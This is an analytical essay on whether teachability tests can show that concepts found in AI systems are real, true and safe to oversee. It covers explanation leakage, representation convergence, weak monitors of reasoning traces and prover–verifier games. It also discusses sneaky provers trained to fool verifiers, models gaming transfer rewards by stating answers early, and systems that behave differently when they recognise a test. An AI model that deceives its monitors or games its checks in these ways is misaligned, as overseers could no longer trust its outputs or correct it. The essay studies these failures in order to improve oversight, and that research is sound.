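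The reward-network experiment shows why a machine student meant to model people should not be chosen by size alone. The network that found the better strategy had layers of only 15 units, tiny by current standards, but it practised 20,000 times. People have vastly more capacity, and almost none of them found the strategy, though many could use it after watching four demonstrations. A machine student with a small memory, an aversion to early losses and only four examples would model these people better than one chosen for its number of weights.

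Chess is a practical domain for measuring how closely networks match human students, because club players are easy to recruit in large numbers. Researchers could teach familiar concepts to players of several strengths, give the same lessons to several kinds of network, and see which network's gains best predict the players' gains. But a network that predicts how club players learn about knight outposts might not predict how a world champion learns an idea that no human has had.

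## Whether a pass shows that the concept is real

Whether a pass shows that a concept is real depends on what "real" means, because networks and people can both learn a false concept. A concept is general if it applies to cases beyond the lesson. It is shared if different learners arrive at it, including learners that never had this teacher. It is true if what it implies about the world is correct.

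Kling and Horwitz's verdict on two bishops against a knight was general but false. Later books repeated the verdict without reaching it independently, so its appearance in them did not make it shared.

### Success beyond the lesson

The argument from a pass to a general concept has three premises:

1. The held-out cases were not in the lesson, so the student cannot have remembered the answers.
2. A matching student did worse after the comparison lesson, so the gain did not come from general improvement.
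3. The lesson did not give away the answers in some other way.

If all these premises hold, the student learned something from the lesson that applies beyond it. Researchers can design the test so that the premises about memory and general improvement hold. A giveaway is harder to rule out, because signals that raise a student's score can be hidden in the lesson.

Even then, the student may have learned a general concept other than the intended one. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these people could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and the texts can't show which. A student that learned either concept would score perfectly on more texts of the same kind. Only cases that separate the two, such as a female doctor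 or a male nurse, would reveal which one it had learned.

### Scoring explanations by what a student learns

Research on explanations shows in detail how answers can leak. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, measured the value of an explanation by how much it helps a student to predict the teacher. Their teacher was a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. An explanation highlighted the tenth of a review's words that mattered most to the verdict, according to one of several methods for finding them. One student learned from reviews and verdicts alone, while another also saw the highlighted words. Both then predicted the teacher's verdicts on new reviews without any highlighting. Their score was

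A = share of new reviews on which the student's verdict equals the teacher's,

and the value of the explanation was the second student's score minus the first's.

Withholding explanations during the examination matters because an explanation can encode the answer. Pruthi and colleagues built explanations that gave away the answer by highlighting the first tenth of the words in a positive review and the next tenth in a negative one. A student who saw this highlighting during the examination could score 100% without reading any of the words. They also tried highlighting random words. The table gives some of the scores when the student was BERT, a transformer already trained on a large amount of text, or an LSTM, an older design that processes text word by word.

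| Highlighting in the lesson | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | LSTM student, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| Giveaway | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| Words the teacher attended to | 93.9% | 78.1% |

Random words did not help the BERT student, and the giveaway hurt it. The LSTM student, however, gained 4.7 points from random words and 6.3 from the giveaway, almost as much as the 7.0 it gained from the words the teacher attended to. Pruthi and colleagues do not mark the gains from random words and the giveaway as statistically significant, and both shrank to about a point with 8,000 reviews. Still, a researcher who compared the teacher's words only with no highlighting would have credited them with the full seven points, even though random words might have produced most of that gain.

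The same method was inconclusive with people. Thirty crowdworkers studied 40 reviews with some words highlighted, then predicted the teacher's verdicts on 20 reviews without highlighting. They scored 75% if the highlighted words had been random, 69% if they were the words the teacher attended to, and 68% if they were chosen by another popular method. With about ten people in each group, none of the differences was significant.

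Researchers cannot withhold the explanation when they want to know whether it helps a person who reads it while judging a case. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) counted an explanation as leaking if a model could predict the answer from the explanation alone. They estimated that about 85% of explanations written by people leaked the answer in one collection of questions, and 97% in another. To correct for this, they measured the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then took the unweighted average of the two.

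Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise a reader's accuracy from 50% to 90%, while the other ten lower it from 50% to 40%. The overall gain is 35 points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is (40 − 10)/2 = 15. The adjustment only stops the leaking explanations from dominating the score. Hase and colleagues do not regard a leaking explanation as a bad one, since good explanations usually mention the conclusion.

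The choice between a reader and a trained student can reverse the result. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested whether an explanation of one answer helps to predict the same model's answer to another question about the passage. A judge, GPT-5-mini, read the explanation while making its prediction. A smaller student model instead trained on explanations and then made its predictions without them. These are the gains in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, when the model to be predicted was Llama 3:

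| Explanation | Judge | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +15.3 |
| Most influential sentence of the passage | +16.9 | −1.0 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +0.5 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.8 |

The judge's prompts, as Hong and Roth print them, contain both questions and the first answer but not the passage. A quoted sentence may therefore have helped the judge just by showing it some of the text. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised the judge's score by 4.5 points. The student could see the passage during the examination, so it had less to gain from a quotation.

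Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was also unrelated to Llama. When the judge read the reasoning of two other models instead, its predictions of Llama's answers still improved by 19.0 and 22.8 points. An explanation can be useful without revealing much about the model that wrote it. For a teachability test, the trained student's score is more relevant, because the claim is that the student learned something it can use after the lesson.

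### Concepts that different learners arrive at

A pass shows that one student could learn the concept from this teacher, but not that other learners would find it. The second conclusion also requires that learners tend to discover for themselves the concepts that are easy to teach them, and that they do so because of how the world is structured, not because they share a design or the same data. Two hypotheses about convergence support these premises.

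John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, sets out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The hypothesis starts from the claim that only a small part of the information about most systems matters far away from them. A cook on the other side of the kitchen needs to know the temperature of the water in a pan, but not the position of each molecule. According to the hypothesis, summaries like temperature are the concepts that people typically use, and a wide variety of other minds would learn roughly the same ones. A chess example might be a locked pawn structure, which still shapes the game 20 moves later, when most other details of the position no longer matter.

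One reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that languages, cultures and even academic fields form different abstractions, although all people have similar brains. The objection is stronger for specialised ideas than for everyday ones such as trees or temperature, and superhuman concepts are likely to be specialised. The hypothesis is also hard to apply to superhuman concepts, because if natural concepts are the ones people already use, a concept no person has is natural only if people would have reached it with more experience.

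*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the related proposal that as networks become more capable, they are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when they have learned from different kinds of data. The usual evidence comes from comparing how two networks arrange the same items. If a photograph's five nearest neighbours in one network include three of its five nearest in the other, their overlap for that photograph is 0.6. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), another common measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of items and reaches 1 when the patterns match.

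Supporters can point to many results. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" across designs, kinds of data and even the human brain, but adds that nobody agrees on what the networks are converging to. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share the same representation, more capable models should match brain activity more closely.

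Researchers dispute how much of the measured convergence is genuine. Studies often report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of another. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so larger networks have more chances to match by luck. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items to estimate the scores expected by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after their correction, the growth of CKA with model size largely disappeared, while agreement about near neighbours kept growing. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that applying the correction to a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, so global convergence remains an open question.

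Other results suggest that networks form similar representations partly because people build and train them in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between untrained ones. The untrained models had learned nothing, so their similarity must have come from their design and their inputs. The trained models were also most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

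In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. One would expect this if the models had mostly learned which words appear together in their training texts.

Two papers also raise philosophical objections. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that they cannot converge to the underlying reality in Huh and colleagues' account, because that reality consists of events, and events are not representations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns against concluding that models recover reality itself, and finds it more defensible to say that they converge on a shared statistical model of what they observe.

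The larger problem for a teachability test is that this evidence is about average similarity over many ordinary items. Networks could represent nearly all of these items similarly and still differ on one rare concept. Schut and colleagues looked for AlphaZero's concepts in positions where two strong versions of the program chose different moves, and convergence is probably weakest in those positions.

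### Image features that people cannot see

One experiment with photographs comes close to a teachability test for a concept that people lack. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied why a tiny change to an image, invisible to people, can make a network call a dog a cat. They proposed that networks use features that predict the label well but that small changes can reverse. If y is the label (+1 or −1) and f(x) the value of the feature in image x, then

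useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

robustly useful: E[min over allowed changes δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where E is the average over images, and ρ and γ are positive thresholds. Suppose f is always +1 or −1 and matches the label in 80% of images. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If small changes can flip it in half of the images where it matches, it matches in only 40%, and the average falls to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The feature is useful but not robust.

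Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features are enough to learn from. For each training image, they picked a class at random, altered the pixels slightly until a trained network assigned the image to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the images looked like ordinary photographs with mostly wrong labels. A new network trained only on these images still correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, and 87.9% of those in a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

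In a stricter version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so all dogs, for example, might be labeled as cats. A network that learned what people see would have given wrong answers on the test. The new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, against about 10% for guessing. Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of five different designs on such images. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's altered images, which suggests that they rely on similar features.

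Several network designs therefore use these features. The features also predict the correct labels of ordinary photographs, so they are more than a quirk of the first network. Yet people do not use them, which counts against the idea that all capable learners share every useful concept.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether the networks were different enough, since all of them had learned from labelled images. The researchers also tried three methods that learn from images without labels: matching altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches and removing added noise. For each method, they divided the accuracy a network reached with only the invisible features by the accuracy it reached with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the methods was 31% for the invisible features and 79% for features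 that resist small changes, which usually look meaningful to people.

Altered images showed the same pattern. They fooled networks of other designs that had also learned from labels, but rarely fooled networks that had learned by another method, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. That conclusion may be too strong, because the features did predict correct labels, and training without labels does little to make a network retain faint patterns. The failures may partly reflect what those students were trained to do.

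The results fit a weaker version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which learners mainly share the features that survive small changes to the input. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) supports this version. Images altered to fool a network that resists such changes also fooled ordinary networks of other designs more often than images altered to fool an ordinary network did. Researchers could apply the same idea to chess by changing a position in small ways that should not affect the concept, such as moving an irrelevant pawn, and checking whether the student still recognises the concept.

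### Learning the teacher's errors

The argument that a pass shows the concept is true relies on two premises, that the student agrees with the teacher on new cases and that the teacher is right. A test that scores agreement does not check whether the teacher is right.

*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* shows that a student can match its teacher closely and still be far from the correct answer. It defines the student's imitation error as the average of ½(t − s)² over all cases, and its true error as the average of ½(t₀ − s)², where s is the student's answer, t the teacher's and t₀ the correct one. If the correct answer is 10 and the teacher says 8, a student that also says 8 has an imitation error of 0 and a true error of 2 in that case.

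| Student's answer | Imitation error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The student who answers 7 and the one who answers 9 are equally good imitators, but one is much further from the truth. The perfect imitator does worse than the student who missed in the right direction. In general,

true error − imitation error = teacher's error + average of (t₀ − t)(t − s),

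so when imitation is perfect, the student inherits exactly the teacher's error.

The analysis then considers a task with a factor that the teacher cannot represent. As this factor becomes more important, the student's true error rises, but its imitation error and every step of its training stay exactly the same, so comparing the student with the teacher cannot reveal the problem. This result comes from small idealised networks, but the reason for it is simple. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, and the missing factor does not affect them.

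An outside standard does not guarantee truth either. For more than a thousand years, astronomers taught Ptolemy's system, in which the Sun and planets move around the Earth. Students who learned it could predict where a planet would appear on nights that no lesson had covered, and they could check their predictions against the sky. Galileo exposed the error in 1610 with an observation on which Ptolemy's system and its rivals disagreed. Ptolemy's system always placed Venus between the Earth and the Sun, where it could never look nearly full, but Galileo saw it nearly full through a telescope.

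The best outside measure depends on what is claimed about the concept. If the claim is that it helps a player win, students can play games before and after the lesson, preferably from positions where the concept applies. Small effects take many games to detect. If there are no draws and the lesson raises a student's winning rate from 50% to 52%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 4,900 games, which is feasible for a network but not for a grandmaster.

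Proof can settle more than game results can, but only for a precise statement. An exhaustive database can check "the bishops win from this position", but someone has to specify exactly when "regroup when the kingside is blocked" applies and what should follow before it can be proved. In the natural sciences, experiments take the place of games and proofs, and they are most informative when the new concept predicts a result that existing theories do not.

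### What a pass does to the odds

How much a pass should raise confidence in a concept depends on how often artefacts pass as well. An artefact here is a candidate that fits the cases in which researchers found it but is not general. Suppose that 10% of candidates are real in the sense of being general, and that 60% of real concepts pass the test. By Bayes' rule,

P(real | pass) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × a),

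where a is the share of artefacts that pass. For 1,000 candidates, the result is as follows.

| Artefacts that pass | Real concepts among the passes | Artefacts among the passes | Chance that a passing concept is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| 30% | 60 | 270 | 18% |

If hidden signals raise the share of artefacts that pass from 5% to 30%, the chance that a passing concept is real falls from better than even to less than one in five. The students' scores could be identical in both cases. A lower prior also reduces this chance. If only 1% of candidates are real, a pass raises the chance to just 11%, even when only 5% of artefacts pass.

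The calculation also shows why the student's agreement with the teacher is such weak evidence that a concept is true. A false but general concept is as easy to imitate as a true one, so both pass equally often. If half of the general concepts in a collection are true, about half of the general concepts that pass will be true.

### Measuring the artefact rate with dummy concepts

Researchers cannot work out the artefact rate from theory, because it depends on the teacher, the student, the lesson and how they chose the candidates. They have to measure it by putting dummy concepts, which they know to be meaningless, through the same test. Pruthi and colleagues' random highlighting and Schut and colleagues' random vectors were dummies of this kind.

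A dummy should go through every stage that a real candidate does. A random vector may be too easy to reject because it skips the search that fits AlphaZero's candidate vectors to particular lines of play. Researchers could make a tougher dummy by running that search after randomly swapping which line in each pair counts as preferred. They would then find prototypes for it, have AlphaZero supply the move probabilities and choose a student in the usual way. If training on those probabilities generally moves students towards the teacher's play, students of the dummy will benefit too, and the measured rate will include that effect.

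Estimating a low pass rate precisely takes a fair number of dummies. If one of 20 passes, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. In the example above, the chance that a passing concept is real could then range from 21% to 98%. If ten of 200 pass, the interval narrows to between 2.4% and 9%, and the chance is between 43% and 74%.

### When several students pass

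Passes by several students are stronger evidence than a single pass, but only to the extent that the students would make different mistakes. In the example with an artefact rate of 5%, 60 real concepts and 45 artefacts pass with one student, so the chance that a passing candidate is real is 57%. If a second student's results are independent of the first's, 36 of those real concepts and about two of the artefacts pass again, and the chance rises to 94%. If the two students are similar enough that half of the artefacts that pass with the first also pass with the second, about 22 artefacts remain alongside the 36 real concepts, and the chance is only 62%.

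Pruthi and colleagues' results show that repeating a test with a nearly identical student adds little evidence. They ranked several explanation methods by how much each helped a student, then repeated the ranking with other students. When they changed only settings such as the size and learning rate of one kind of student, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.95. Across different kinds of student and ways of using the explanations, the average was 0.52.

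Testing students with different network designs is not always enough to show that a concept is real. Networks of five designs could learn the invisible image features, but networks trained by other methods used those features much less. For AlphaZero, a Leela Chess Zero network would be a better second student than another AlphaZero checkpoint, but it also learned through self-play. A network trained to predict human moves would differ more from AlphaZero, and a person would differ most.

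## Whether a pass makes the concept safe to oversee

A system can make bad decisions using a concept that is general and true, because it may apply the concept where it doesn't hold or use it to do harm. A student that passes a teachability test has learned to use the concept but may not be able to recognize when the system is misusing it.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer must be able to recognise when the system relies on the concept, predict what the concept recommends, and notice when the system misapplies it or uses it harmfully. Teachability tests mostly measure prediction, because the student's task is to give the right move or label.

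Suppose a hospital's AI system uses a pattern in patients' overnight heart rate to decide who can go home. A trainee learns the pattern from examples and then makes the same decision as the system for every held-out patient. But beta-blockers, a common group of heart drugs, slow the pulse and can hide the rise that an infection normally causes. If no patient in the examples was taking them, the trainee has no reason to distrust the pattern in patients who are, and so agrees when the system sends home an infected patient on beta-blockers.

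A second trainee learned the pattern less well but knows more about drugs. The table compares the two trainees on 1,000 decisions, 20 of which the system got wrong.

| | Trainee A | Trainee B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the system | 1,000 | 950 |
| Objects to a wrong decision | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Objects to a correct decision | 0 of 980 | 35 of 980 |

Trainee A is the better student but useless as an overseer. Marking the answers against what was best for the patients would still put A ahead, with 98% to B's 96%. The difference shows only in how they handle the system's mistakes. B catches 15 of the 20 errors (75% recall), but only 15 of B's 50 objections are justified (30% precision).

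Researchers therefore need a separate test of whether a student can oversee a concept. They could show the student a mixture of sound decisions and known mistakes, then measure the precision and recall of its objections. To test whether the student recognizes the concept in use, they could ask it which decisions depended on the concept, then check its answers by removing the concept's vector from the network and seeing which decisions change.

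### Finishing a stronger model's reasoning

The closest evidence on whether teachability helps oversight comes from language models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 such reasoning traces from 12 openly available models. The models worked on 5,000 competition mathematics problems (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic questions from law school admission tests (LSAT).

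The researchers cut each trace off at many points, gave the part before the cut to a much weaker model, and recorded whether the weak model could finish the problem correctly. They used two weak models, with 3.8 billion and about 1 billion weights, and only problems that all 12 strong models had solved. A strong model's first-order transfer utility is the weak models' average accuracy over all the cuts:

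FOTU(T) = (1/|X|) Σ μ_T(x)

Here T is the strong model, X is the set of cuts (from 2% to 100% of the trace, in steps of 2%), and μ_T(x) is the weak models' accuracy after reading the first x% of T's traces. If there were only four cuts and the weak models scored 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the transfer utility would be 60%. If they scored 10%, 10%, 20% and 90%, it would be 32.5%. The complete traces are equally useful in both cases, but in the second the weak models can't follow where the reasoning is going until near the end.

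This resembles a teachability test in which the partial trace is the lesson. But the weak model's weights don't change, and it is tested on the same problem the trace is about. High transfer utility therefore shows that the reasoning helps with that problem, but not that the weak model has learned something it could use on another.

A model could also score well by stating the answer at the start. When Roytburg and colleagues counted only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared, the ranking of the models stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84. They also defined a second-order transfer utility, which is high when the weak models' first correct answers are spread evenly along the traces.

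More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility. The correlation was −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for trace length. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th of 12 on transfer utility.

The correlation is weaker evidence about models in general than its narrow confidence interval (−0.42 to −0.36) suggests. An interval that narrow requires thousands of data points, but the traces came from only 12 models, and traces from the same model are not independent. Comparing the 12 models' overall ranks for accuracy and transfer utility gives a correlation of −0.17, which could easily be chance. Kimi-K2-Thinking went against the trend, ranking third in accuracy and first in transfer utility.

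Roytburg and colleagues then tested oversight more directly. A weak model acted as a monitor, reading complete traces and judging whether each was correct. Some of the wrong traces contained natural errors, from problems that most of the strong models had failed. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the conclusion, keeping the length within 15% of the original. The table shows the correlations between strong models' transfer utility and the precision of the 3.8-billion-weight monitor on their traces.

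| Problems | Errors | Correlation with precision | After allowing for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Inserted | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| MATH | Natural | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| LSAT | Inserted | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | Inserted | 0.77 | −0.09 |

On MATH, higher transfer utility also correlated with higher recall (0.62 and 0.71). On LSAT, it predicted fewer false alarms but not fewer missed errors, and missed errors are usually the bigger danger in oversight. On GPQA, controlling for length removed the effect, and with natural errors the association was negative (−0.71).

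Roytburg and colleagues attribute the difference to what a monitor needs to know. A weak model can check arithmetic or a logical step using only the trace, but to check a claim in graduate-level chemistry, it needs facts that it doesn't have and the trace can't supply. If this explanation is right, the GPQA result is more relevant to superhuman concepts, because an overseer of such a concept also lacks knowledge that the system has.

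The researchers warn that their findings are correlations, and that they have not shown that raising a model's transfer utility would make it easier to monitor. Each correlation in the table comes from at most 12 strong models, and no people took part. Inserted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. On MATH, the monitor's F1 score for GPT-OSS-120B's traces was 0.83 with inserted errors and 0.47 with natural ones.

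### Provers and verifiers

Earlier research trained models to be checkable instead of measuring whether they were. In 2021 Anil and colleagues proposed prover–verifier games, in which a strong network, the prover, tries to convince a weaker one, the verifier. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models solving primary-school mathematics problems. In its main experiment, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

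The prover played two roles. As the helpful prover, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. As the sneaky prover, it earned a reward for convincing solutions that were wrong. Each round began by training the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds, so a trick that worked in one round tended to fail in the next. The aim was a verifier with two properties:

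- completeness: it accepts the helpful prover's solutions, which are correct
- soundness: it rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could produce

Soundness corresponds to the student noticing when the concept is misused, which an ordinary teachability test doesn't check. Kirchner and colleagues could only approximate soundness, since nobody can try every possible deception. But over the rounds, new sneaky provers generally needed more training to find a convincing wrong solution.

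The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. They had also trained a prover only to get correct answers, and its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. After the prover–verifier game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as the original model's, and the prover kept about half of the accuracy gained by training only for correctness. The researchers call the lost half a legibility tax.

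The evidence about deception is weaker. People became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, but this result comes from a ten-person pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their scores.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable and the solutions were poor when the verifier was ten times weaker than in the main experiment. When it was as strong as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

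A legible solution lets the reader check the answer, but it may not explain how the model found it. A prover could use an unfamiliar concept to find an answer, then justify it with a conventional argument. The overseer could approve the answer without recognising that the prover had used the concept.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), made this separation deliberate by training one model to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a form that a verifier can check. The reward required the translation to reach the solver's answer but not to follow its reasoning. On 1,024 test problems, the translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time.

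| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the older way | 22.3% |

The translator almost eliminated the loss of accuracy. Some of the older method's loss may have occurred because Kim and Lee did not let the single prover reason before writing its proof. They also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

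### Rewarding transfer to other models

If transfer to a weaker model is a good sign, an obvious next step is to train for it. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen language model. They cut off its reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and had a smaller model, the receiver, try to finish the problem. The larger model earned a reward of 1 if the receiver reached the right answer and 0.1 if its own answer was right, plus a reward for correct formatting.

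Training for transfer generally improved the larger model's own performance. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 9.8% to 14.8%, compared with 11.6% after ordinary training for correct answers. On GPQA, it rose from 32.4% to 34.8%, compared with 33.0% after ordinary training. Lee and colleagues also took the most common answer among many attempts at each problem to measure how consistently the model reasons. The next table gives results on 500 MATH problems with different receivers.

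| Receiver | Average accuracy | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen, 3 billion weights | 77.0% | 84.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 74.0% | 82.0% |

The method helped when the receiver was a Qwen model, like the larger model, but not when it was a Llama model. The Llama receiver may have been worse at mathematics, which would have made its rewards less informative. Or the larger model may have learned to write in a way that particularly suits Qwen models. If so, the training would be less likely to help people, who resemble neither family.

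The experiment did not test whether people could follow the reasoning or monitors could check it. A model could also easily earn the reward without becoming clearer, by working out the answer and stating it early. If the answer first appears 80% of the way through the text, a random cut between 30% and 90% leaves it in only one time in six. If it first appears 20% of the way through, every cut leaves it in, and the receiver can copy it. Lee and colleagues do not report that their model did this, but their reward would have encouraged it.

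In one experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. In each round they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, then trained a new verifier on the results. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but the ten people in the pilot judged the solutions no more accurately in later rounds.

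Training on a teachability test would have the same weakness. A score that predicts understanding in today's models may stop predicting it once models are trained to raise it. Researchers would need to keep some students and human checkers out of training and use them only for the final test. They could also delete any answers stated in the lessons, as Roytburg and colleagues did in their check on transfer utility.

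### Concepts that escape the test

One objection is that a teachability test discards the concepts that most need oversight. Schut and colleagues dropped 97.6% of their candidate concepts. Many of these were probably artefacts, but any real concepts among them still influence AlphaZero's moves, and people would find them especially hard to follow.

For oversight, researchers should keep the concepts the student fails to learn and measure how much each one affects the system's decisions. Discarding them made sense when the aim was to find something to teach grandmasters. A concept may be safe to ignore if removing its vector changes one decision in 10,000. If removing it changes one in 20, researchers should restrict the system or check those decisions in some other way, even though nobody has managed to learn the concept.

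Another worry is that a system might teach only part of the concept it uses. Suppose the hospital's system also sends patients home sooner when beds are scarce, but its lessons cover only heart rate. A student could then predict its decisions perfectly on quiet days without knowing that the number of free beds matters. This would happen without any deception if all the lesson cases came from quiet days.

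The remedy is to test the student on the system's real decisions instead of cases chosen by the teacher, but this can take a large sample. If the concept taught to the student and the one the system uses disagree in one case out of 500, a test of 100 random cases has only an 18% chance of including a disagreement. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,500 cases. Even then, a system that recognised the test could behave differently during it.

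Kim and colleagues acknowledge that teaching by dialogue has this limit. Their approach relies on a cooperative model and might miss important behaviour in a deceptive one, so they think methods that inspect a network's internals are better suited to high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two by questioning a model while changing its internal states and comparing its explanations with the effects. In the hospital example, researchers could suppress the part of the network that responds to the number of free beds. If the model's decisions changed, an explanation based only on heart rate would be incomplete.

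A harmful concept can also pass the test, because the score measures how well a student learns the concept, not whether anyone should use it. For example, a system that sells loans might discover that people accept worse terms just after another lender has turned them down. Any salesperson could learn this from one sentence and would pass the test.

Teaching such a concept to a person at least gives someone a chance to object, while a concept taught only to a network can pass the test without anyone finding out what it is. But teaching it to people also spreads the ability to exploit others, so researchers who suspect that a concept is dangerous should limit who learns it and keep control of the lesson materials.

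### Learning what the model knows

Alignment researchers have proposed other ways for people to benefit from knowledge that only a model has. In imitative generalisation, a machine searches for written notes that would let people label cases correctly themselves. Paul Christiano described the idea in 2020 as "learning the prior", and Beth Barnes explained it in 2021 under its present name. The search looks for notes z that maximise

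log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where P(z) is how plausible people find the notes before they see any data, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that a person using the notes gives case xᵢ its correct label, yᵢ.

For example, suppose people give one set of notes a 1% chance of being right and label 70% of cases correctly with it. They give a more complicated set a 0.01% chance but label 90% of cases correctly with it. The simpler set scores higher with ten labelled cases, but the complicated set scores higher with 20 because the additional evidence outweighs its lower plausibility.

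People then read the winning notes and use them to label new cases, and a network learns to imitate their labels. As in a teachability test with human students, the notes have to improve human performance, but they must also seem plausible to people. A person could therefore reject a rule that fits the data but is wrong, such as one that treats snow in the background as proof that a dog is a husky. The method has the same difficulty with complicated concepts, because the best notes may be far too long to read. One proposed solution is to have other AI systems help people find and use the parts they need.

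Eliciting latent knowledge is a different problem, which Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the footage looks normal, but the system may have information that the diamond is gone. The aim is to train the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?" using that information.

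Training a system on questions that people can already answer doesn't guarantee that it will report what it knows. It may instead learn to report what a person watching the footage would believe. Both behaviors give the same answers whenever people know the truth, so the training examples don't distinguish between them.

The overseer in this scenario already understands what it means for the diamond to be in the vault, and doesn't have to learn how the system detects that it is missing. One strategy discussed in the 2021 report is to use AI to improve people's understanding until they can judge such cases themselves. The report's objection is that training might find ways of predicting the world that human science would not reach in time. A concept that people repeatedly fail to learn could be one of these, so eliciting latent knowledge matters most for concepts that fail the teachability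 test.

### Checking without understanding

People can sometimes verify a result without learning anything about how a machine reached it. Suppose a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them, and a friend claims the colours differ. The person hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks the friend whether they have changed places. If the balls were the same colour, the friend would be right only half the time, and the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers would therefore be strong evidence that the colours differ, even though the person still couldn't see the difference.

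Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the idea to conversations between people and language models, and warns that neither is as reliable as the theory assumes. A person may misjudge even a prescribed check, and an honest model may fail to answer a fair question well. The paper contrasts most work on prover–verifier games, which uses the games for training, with Amit and colleagues' self-proving models. Those models must convince a fixed, hand-written verifier that each answer is correct, and the verifier must be sound against every possible prover.

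Mathematics offers the strongest case for checking without understanding. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. If the proof passes, people can rely on the theorem even if nobody understands the argument. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

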